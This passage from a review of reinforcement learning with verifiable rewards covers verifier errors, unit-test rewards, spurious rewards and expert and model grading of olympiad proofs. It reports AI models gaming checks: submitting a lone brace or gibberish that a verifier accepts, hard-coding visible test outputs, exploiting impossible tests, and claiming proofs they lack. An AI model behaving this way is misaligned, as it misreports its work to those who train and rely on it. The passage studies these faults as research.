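Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage, because a model can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues built a checker for arithmetic tasks that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". A model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When they made another such trigger work only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which also depends on whether the model produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

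### Training against a model that checks answers

A language model can recognize equivalent answers that no rule covers. Huang and colleagues applied the rules first and asked a model only about answers the rules rejected. On one dataset, this raised the share of right answers accepted from 84% to 92%.

Training Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based verifier alone raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 41.0 to 55.0. Adding a small general-purpose model as a second verifier brought the score to 57.3 but lengthened training by about a quarter.

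Next, they trained the small model specifically to check answers. On fixed data, it recovered 62% of the right answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and was also less likely to accept wrong ones. But after about 450 training steps with this better verifier, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. Accuracy later collapsed. The model being trained had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long runs of meaningless text, which the verifier marked as correct. The best version saved before the collapse scored 55.6, barely better than with rules alone.

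Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer. Verifiers that write out reasoning before their verdict were often easy to fool, and one accepted 78% of the fake answers of one type. Two versions of xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict directly, accepted at most about 1%. The researchers suggest that misleading text can steer a verifier's reasoning, and that giving a verdict directly avoids this. When they used xVerify in training, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessments throughout.

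The small general-purpose model also accepted many fake answers, though the problem had not appeared during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the 7-billion-parameter model they were training was too weak to find the loophole. If so, a verifier that works when training a small model may fail when training a stronger one.

### Unit tests as a reward

Very different programs can usually solve the same programming problem, so the training software runs the model's code on chosen inputs and checks the outputs instead of comparing the code to a reference text. Each check is a unit test, and the reward is usually 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise.

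However, tests cover only the cases someone chose. If a program should work out how many pencils anyone has left, but its only test uses Mia's numbers, code that always prints 19 will pass. Code that assumes every pack holds 8 pencils will also pass, and will keep passing until someone tests another pack size. Ruling out errors on every possible input takes a formal proof.

Early benchmarks often had too few tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, fell by as much as 28.9% when its tests were expanded 80-fold. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests taken from open-source projects often check for one specific change, so they can reject other valid solutions.

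Training on weak tests does not always teach a model to exploit them. In one experiment in the survey, leaky tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on separate tests, and the problem did not grow over 800 steps. Models that learn from other models' traces may be more at risk. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on traces, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking, and then used reinforcement learning in a setting where the models' code could overwrite its own tests. Two of the six were reward hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

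### Passing tests compared with human review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, whose tests check whether a model's repair works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR asked project maintainers, who decide which changes enter the code, to review models' repairs.

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Of these repairs, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and METR did not tell them who had written each repair. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate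 of 34% would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests. The tests rarely failed a valid repair. Maintainers reviewed failed repairs for 27 problems and found a valid repair for only one of them.

A rejection doesn't always mean the code was wrong. Reviewers rejected many repairs for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which tests do not measure. Other repairs did not fix the reported problem or broke something else, and these are clear false positives. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The study shows that test scores overstated how much of the models' code was ready to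 use, but it does not measure what newer models can do.

### When code satisfies the tests but not the task

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem without human reviewers. It has 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The coding agent can see and run the first set, which checks features one at a time. The second set is hidden and checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test might use all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets.

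The score is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

The agents included OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and an open-source agent running models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. Nearly all of them passed almost every visible test. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but more rounds of revision did not reliably close them.

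Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but this is too broad. In one extreme case, an agent asked for a compiler wrote 2,900 lines that looked up stored outputs for the visible tests, which clearly evades the task. More often, agents built features that worked alone but did not share data properly, a fault that an honest programmer who ran out of time could also leave. The gap is a good measure of how far visible tests overstate quality, but not of how often agents cheat.

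*ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes this ambiguity by changing coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. Any pass then means that the model exploited the tests. Frontier models often did, and stronger models generally did so more. This seems to conflict with SpecBench, where stronger models had smaller gaps. Stronger models may be better both at solving solvable tasks properly and at finding loopholes when there is no proper solution.

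### Rewards that carry no information

The checks in all these cases are imperfect but still separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed even that signal. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

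| Reward during training | What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards from a coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But in other model families, Llama and OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI), scores mostly stayed flat or fell under random and incorrect rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

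Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code, which appeared in 65% of its answers before training. The model could not run the code, so it wrote the output it predicted. It got 61% of these answers right, compared with 28% of its answers in plain language. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to over 90%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The traces are also misleading, because they present predicted output as if the program had run.

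Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habit, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the clip in GRPO's objective. Without the clip, these rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down, and the effects should cancel out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a worked example in *Reasoning or Memorization*. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Once its probability has fallen below 0.68, the clip blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up. The upper limit never blocks increases, because no probability can reach 1.02. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, so the effects balance. The clip therefore favors what the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed it, the consistent gain disappeared, although results in single runs still rose or fell by chance.

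Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it brings out memorized test questions. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

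The first experiment is strong evidence that the test was in the model's training data. The second is weaker evidence that memorization explains the whole gain, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They are long calculations with many decimals, for which the model initially spreads its probability over several possible next tokens. The clip has little effect in such cases, whether or not the question was in the training data. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers.

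Other work suggests that random rewards can help even without leaked questions. Chen et al. (2026) argue this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They found that the clip makes a model's output more predictable, but that this alone does not improve it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training in which strings of random tokens replaced the questions. For OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, the results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper's explanation is that the prompt brings out useful behavior, which some of the random updates happen to reinforce.

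The low starting score also made the gains look larger. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher without the standard chat formatting, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought it back to that score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points.

### What a higher score shows

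The gain from a correct reward therefore needs to be compared with the gain from a useless one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, these gains were 29.1 and 21.4 points, so only 7.7 points depended on the reward being correct. Even that difference does not show that the model's steps improved. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training on verifiable rewards changed which outputs a model produced but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

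Correct rewards can still teach a model something. On new arithmetic problems from Wu and colleagues, the Qwen model trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. R1's lead over V3 on the 2025 AIME is also far larger than any gain from random rewards on that exam.

DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B is harder to interpret because the model belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and came out after the 2024 AIME, on which DeepSeek tested it. DeepSeek also did not report a run with random rewards. Many other results have the same weakness, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. One of them is the experiment by Lv and colleagues, which reversed 40% of rewards and measured Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. The model may have tolerated the wrong rewards partly because it had little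 need for correct ones.

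## The Open Proof Corpus: right answers with wrong proofs

A rise in right answers does not show whether the steps behind them improved. In competition mathematics, experts can check the steps by asking a model for a full proof and grading it as they would a student's. The steps must be correct and sufficient to prove the result. Graders usually read only the finished proof, not the longer reasoning trace before it, so they learn little about how the model found the proof.

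### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Its six problems require proofs, while the AIME, one of the contests students take to qualify, asks only for numerical answers. Each model tried each problem four times. Two experts independently scored every solution out of seven, so a perfect total was 42.

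DeepSeek's original R1, despite its high AIME scores, averaged 2.0 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, the highest of the models released before the problems became public. The May 2025 version of R1 averaged 12.6. Seven of the 11 models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of those seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks. Models have since far surpassed these scores.

The most common fault was bad logic, such as a step with no justification. OpenAI's o3-mini often called crucial steps "trivial" and skipped them. Other models noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which can produce the right number but is not a proof. Petrov and colleagues trace some errors to training on outcome rewards, which teaches models to put a final answer in a box. Alibaba's QwQ, for example, correctly worked out that all even numbers solve a problem, then boxed only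 the number 2.

Students who fail a problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed success. Petrov and colleagues name only two exceptions, both attempts by o3.

However, USAMO problems are much harder than AIME problems, so a model may fail them because it cannot find a solution. Measuring the gap between answer accuracy and proof accuracy requires grading both on the same problems.

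### How 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs

Largely the same group made that comparison as part of a bigger project, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), which collected 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems, about 84% of them at high-school level. Six models, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, wrote the proofs. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. They rated 43% of the proofs correct, but this figure is a poor measure of the models' ability because the researchers chose problems that models would solve about half the time.

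Judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect, with no partial credit, and wrote a short reason. The guidelines defined which small omissions were acceptable, so judges would not reject a proof for skipping a routine detail. Judges could decline to grade a proof or flag their verdict as uncertain, which they did for under 3% of proofs.

After the first few hundred proofs, judges also saw a list of possible faults that o4-mini had written, without its verdict. This could have pulled their judgments toward the model's. The researchers found no significant difference in how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the judges' before and after the change.

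Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Suppose each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This simplifies to p² − p + 0.048 = 0, whose smaller solution is

p = (1 − √(1 − 0.192)) / 2 = (1 − 0.899) / 2 ≈ 0.05

If the judges' mistakes were independent, each judge would therefore be wrong about 5% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error, and when one judge overlooks an error, the other is more likely to overlook it too, so both agree on the wrong verdict.

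### Right answers whose proofs fail

To compare answers with proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues used 112 problems from MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent competitions. The problems came from the 2025 AIME and three similar contests, and each has a definite final answer. The researchers asked models for full solutions and kept only those with the right answer, generating new ones where necessary. The judges then graded the proofs so that the researchers could estimate how often each model gives both a right answer and a valid proof.

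Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 reached the right answer about equally often. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by about 8%, but o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%.

The paper estimates that 59.5% of all o3's attempts had correct proofs. If that figure were the share of correct answers with valid proofs, requiring a valid proof would have cut o3's accuracy by about 40%, not almost 30%. The smaller drop means that roughly seven in ten of o3's correct answers had a valid proof, compared with about nine in ten of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. An outcome reward would have given full marks to all of both models' correct answers, whether or not their proofs were valid.

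Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems. Among the main branches of competition mathematics, they were most common in geometry.

One of R1's proofs in the corpus shows how small a fatal flaw can be. It concerns three positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, and it concludes that

(a + b)/(a + b + 1) + (b + c)/(b + c + 1) + (c + a)/(c + a + 1) ≥ 2

R1 correctly shows that the left side is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c, and that S is at least 3. It then puts 3 in place of S and concludes that the left side is at least 3 − 1 = 2. But S is subtracted, so a larger S makes the bound weaker. For example, if a = 8, b = 1 and c = 1/8, then S = 3.5, and the bound guarantees only that the left side is at least 1.83. The inequality is true, and the left side is about 2.32 for these numbers, but R1 has not proved it.

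Other faults are cruder. Grok 3 Mini tested a claim about acute triangles on an equilateral triangle and some numerical examples, attributed the discrepancies to rounding, and concluded that the claim was true for every acute triangle. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often where it was irrelevant and always where the model seemed stuck.

A proof can be marked "incorrect" because a step is false or because one is missing, so some of o3's gap may come from how little it writes down rather than from mistaken reasoning. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions analyzed included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of them.

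### How well models judge proofs

Experts grade too slowly to supply the millions of scores that reinforcement learning needs, so researchers have tried using models as graders. The first results were poor. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a marking scheme and a correct solution for each USAMO problem. One of the models, o3-mini, gave the original R1 19.3 points, while the experts gave it 2.0. o3-mini gave the May version of R1 18.4 points, although the experts had scored that version six times as high as the original.

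Models did much better at the simpler task of marking proofs correct or incorrect. On about 290 proofs from the corpus, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time after one reading, and 90.8% when the researchers took its majority verdict from five. Two human judges agreed about as often. Because some human verdicts are wrong, even a perfect grader would match only about 95% of them. Weaker models were much less reliable. GPT-4.1 scored 61%, not far above the 53% that Dekoninck and colleagues got mostly by guessing.

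Accuracy also depended on which proofs a model judged. On undergraduate problems, GPT-5's majority verdict matched the human one 84% of the time, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 88% to 77%. Most of the models tested were worse at judging their own proofs. For example, o3 judged 83% of all proofs correctly but only 77% of its own.

Models could still help choose among several attempts. When o4-mini wrote eight proofs of each problem and compared them in pairs to find the best, 47% of the chosen proofs were correct, up from 26% without selection. Judging each proof separately raised the figure only to 36%.

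Accuracy alone does not show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, using 435 proofs that experts had scored from 0 to 7. They gave each grader the problem and the proof, with or without a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows how many points the grader's scores were above the experts' on average, with negative numbers where they were below.

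| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| R1 (May 2025) | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

Without extra material, every grader was too generous by about one to two and a half points out of seven. For most, a reference solution alone helped only a little, and a marking scheme helped much more. One likely reason is that a reference solution shows one way to solve the problem but not how many points to deduct for a missing step.

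Ma and colleagues built their best grader, ProofGrader, by giving a strong reasoning model both kinds of material and combining several runs. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. When it picked the best of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points. Picking by the experts' scores gave an average of 4.62, and using a simple grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect gave 2.48.

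These results depend on having a reference solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts found about 85% of the schemes reasonable. An unsolved problem has no reference solution from which to write a scheme, and graders are most lenient when they have neither.

Model graders made similar mistakes on university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that they tended to give some credit to any answer containing something coherent, even if it was irrelevant to the problem. They also rewarded "proofs" of impossible theorems and penalized answers that corrected a false premise.

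Model graders still fell short of human experts in a test from October 2026. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO, matching each error to a deduction in the marking scheme, to produce 48 flawed solutions. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large differences count more than small ones. Two human experts scored 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models.

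Ospanov and colleagues also proposed a new grading method. A model first writes an argument for each possible score from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair these arguments are, focusing on the scores that still look plausible. This method raised agreement with the experts by 26% over ProofGrader and cut the grading error by 14%.

### How far the gap has narrowed

By 2026 the best models could write full proofs of most olympiad problems. On that year's USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). A jury of three models graded these proofs, so some of the scores may be too high.

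In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had earned full marks on the IMO, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the olympiad's organizers for grading, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Research problems were harder, and the best system solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a spring 2026 test drawn from mathematicians' own unpublished work, Nature reported.

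Those tests grade only proofs. ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems with known final answers, is the most useful source on whether right answers now come with valid proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, mainly to compare the style of correct proofs, but they first had to identify those proofs. They counted a solution as correct only if its answer was right and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b graded the justification as complete.

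OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met both conditions on 93.4% of the problems, so the gap between its answers and proofs was at most 6.6 percentage points. That is far below the loss of almost 30% for o3 in 2025, although the problems differ from those in the Open Proof Corpus. For the strongest models, the gap on competition problems has become much smaller.

Other models did much worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met both conditions on 72.0% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60.7% and Qwen3.5-397B on 29.3%. These figures don't show how many of the failures had a right answer, but a smaller test gives an estimate. Petrov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the full proofs in 200 randomly chosen solutions. Checking only the final answer gave the same verdict on 73% of them. Since a wrong answer cannot have a correct proof, nearly all of the other 27% must be right answers whose proofs GPT-5.4 rejected. An answer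 check therefore still passes many bad proofs across a mix of strong and weak models.

Checking completeness as well as the answer raised the agreement to 91.5%. When the researchers examined the disagreements by hand, they found that their own check had made 13 errors. In ten of these, it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. GPT-5.6 Sol's 93.4% may therefore be slightly too high.

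The size of the gap also depends on how a model is asked to write. When Petrov and colleagues told models to be as brief as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 31.7 points. The models tended to skip important steps or assert them without proof, so a model that submits an insufficient proof may still be able to prove the result.

ProofRank also shows how quickly a grader can become outdated. In 2025 Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model on the judges' verdicts. The majority verdict from five of its readings matched the judges on 88% of new proofs from the corpus, but it was right on only 71.5% of ProofRank solutions. Petrov and colleagues think this is because the problems are harder and stronger models make more convincing mistakes.

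Some models have also become much more honest about failure. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91.

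This is not true of every recent model. BrokenArXiv gives full marks for recognizing that a statement is false, two-thirds for admitting failure, and nothing for claiming a proof. A model that always gave up would score 66.7%. On the October edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. Gemini must often have claimed to prove a false statement or, without saying so, changed the statement into one it could prove.

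## CoT-Pass@K and the Stanford tests: whether answer rewards improve the steps

The strongest models now write far more valid proofs than the strongest models of 2025 did, but this doesn't show which part of their training improved the steps. A cleaner test compares a model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains it on outcome rewards alone. Several groups ran such comparisons in 2025 and 2026 and reached conflicting conclusions.

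### More attempts let the base model catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. For each problem they sampled n answers, counted the number c that were right, and computed

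pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. A test's score is the average over its problems.

The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and generally overtook them in mathematics, coding and problems with images. The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model over the course of GRPO training. Scores are percentages on 821 olympiad-level problems that were not in the training set.

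| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy with one attempt almost tripled, but the model solved fewer of the problems within 256 attempts. The pattern was weaker on MATH-500. With 256 attempts, the trained model was one point ahead after 150 training steps and about one point behind after 450.

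On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once over many attempts. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR helps a model find good solutions in fewer attempts but does not let it solve problems that its base model can't. They also found that the base model was already likely to write the kind of trace the trained model wrote, although they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's traces solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had.

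Someone without an answer key cannot tell which of 256 answers is right, so pass@1 matters more than pass@256 in ordinary use. Yue and colleagues chose large values of k to find the limits of a model's ability. Their method works only if right answers usually come from sound reasoning.

### Lucky answers and CoT-Pass@K

If each attempt is independently right with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that guesses right 2% of the time scores 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or 92%, at pass@128. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would score 64% at pass@1024.

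Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made this objection to Yue's conclusion. They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the trace is correct and complete as well. If d of the n sampled answers meet both conditions,

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

Two of the eight pencil-problem traces in the section on DeepSeek-R1 ended in the right answer, one of them through errors that cancelled out. So c = 2 and d = 1, which gives a pass@4 of 1 − 15/70 = 79% and a CoT-Pass@4 of 1 − 35/70 = 50%.

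Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, the variant of GRPO. The base model caught up on pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024, both on the 2024 AIME and on the 2025 AIME, which was too recent to have leaked into the base model's training data. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, which the base model could solve properly within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a test with many physics problems and free-form answers. Its DAPO training had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

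One of the base model's lucky answers was to a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The task was to find the greatest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every such rhombus. The model wrongly treated the rhombus as a square, which should have given 960. But it also misplaced a corner, which halved the result to 480, the right answer.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of lucky answers and read some traces from problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck should matter most. On GSM8K, they found at least one correct trace for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. For the 2024 AIME, they first removed problems whose answers the base model could guess without writing steps. They then found a correct trace for five of the base model's six problems, leaving out one unclear case,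 and for four of the trained model's six.

These numbers are small, and lucky answers are easy to miss. One of the base-model traces that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two errors that cancel. The problem is to find how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items, and one step is to calculate 2,024 − 905 = 1,119. The model writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the difference is still 1,119 and the final answer, 73, is right. A lenient reader might accept the trace because the method is sound, but Wen's definition of a correct trace would exclude it.

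### How far to trust the judge

Wen and colleagues had too many traces to read, so they checked them with an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on traces from the May 2025 version of R1. The model was given the problem and the solution it was checking, but no reference solution or marking scheme. In tests by Ma and colleagues, graders that also lacked both were too generous, and the May 2025 R1 was among the worst.

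To limit errors, Wen and colleagues had the judge read each trace three times, and they reported results separately for traces it accepted at least once, in most readings, and every time. If the judge wrongly accepted a bad trace 20% of the time and its errors were independent, it would accept that trace all three times only 0.8% of the time. However, a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again, so the actual rate would be higher. They also checked the judge's verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems, which is reassuring but does not give an error rate.

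A lenient judge alone would probably not create the gap they found. At K = 1,024, a single wrongly accepted trace is enough to count a problem as solved. This should help the base model, which by their account produces more bad traces with right answers. A more serious worry is that the judge may reject sound traces from the base model because they are terse or badly presented. Testing more models with expert graders would help settle this.

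Yue and colleagues have stronger evidence from coding, where the base models also overtook the trained ones, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork. But the coding evidence is also mixed. Wen and colleagues cite results in which AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with RLVR on mathematics and code, kept a lead over its starting model on a newer set of contest problems.

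CoT-Pass@K therefore shows that pass@k overstated the base model's reasoning on hard, recent mathematics problems. It does not refute the finding that RLVR can reduce the range of problems a model solves. Whether it does may depend on how long the model trains and on what material. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RLVR can take a model beyond its base if the training material follows a planned sequence, or curriculum.

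### Why rewarding answers can improve steps

Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of how a reward that ignores the trace can improve it. Suppose a fraction s of the model's traces are sound. Sound traces end in the right answer with probability α, and unsound ones with probability β. For a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

sound traces: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

unsound traces: −s(α − β) / σ

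where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If sound traces are more likely to end in the right answer, then α is greater than β, and training favors them on average.

When an answer check is used to judge traces, it wrongly accepts a fraction β of unsound traces and wrongly rejects a fraction 1 − α of sound ones, so J from the section on answer checkers equals α − β.

For example, suppose 30% of traces are sound, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. Sound traces then get an average advantage of +1.18 and unsound ones −0.51. If β is instead 0.88, because the model can usually find the answer without its written steps, the advantages shrink to +0.04 and −0.02, and training does very little to make sound traces more likely.

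The theory assumes that α is greater than β, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. A model may have a flawed way of reasoning that happens to produce right answers, and the reward will then reinforce it.

The researchers repeated the DAPO training on about 17,000 questions to see how traces change during training. The share of right answers whose traces the judge rated sound rose from the earliest training steps, but more slowly than accuracy. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but the judge still rated the traces flawed for a substantial share of those answers.

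### The Stanford measures of use and sufficiency

A sound trace may still play no part in producing the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), most of them at Stanford University, tested whether traces help produce the answer and whether they contain enough information to lead a reader to it.

Their measure of use is called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let the trace have T tokens and let y be the model's answer. The researchers cut the trace after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to y. The probability after the full trace is p_T. Then

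CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For two yes-or-no probabilities p and r,

JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − (H(p) + H(r))/2

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

In the pencil problem, suppose the model gives 19 a probability of 5% during the first half of the trace and 95% during the second. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0.71 for the first half and 0 for the second, so CIR is about 0.36. If the model already gives 19 a probability of 90% before it writes any steps and 95% at the end, CIR is below 0.01 because the probability barely changes.

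Cutting the trace removes computation as well as content, so CIR can be high even when a model needs the extra tokens but not their content, as with the filler tokens in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. A low score is therefore good evidence that the model did not need the trace, but a high score is weaker evidence that it used the stated reasoning.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses another model as a reader. The researchers delete the answer from the trace t to get a cleaned trace t′. They ask the reader, GPT-4o-mini, for the answer twice, once with the question q and once without it:

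SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Here ŷ is the reader's answer. If the reasoning is "3 × 8 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19", the reader can still work out 19 after the researchers delete it, even without the question. If the reasoning is "3 × 8 = 24, so the answer is 19", the reader would probably answer 24 without the question and 19 with it, which gives an SR of 0.

Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a capable reader can fill in missing steps. SR also does not test whether the steps are true, so a trace that leads clearly to a wrong answer can score 1.

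### Results on 40 tasks

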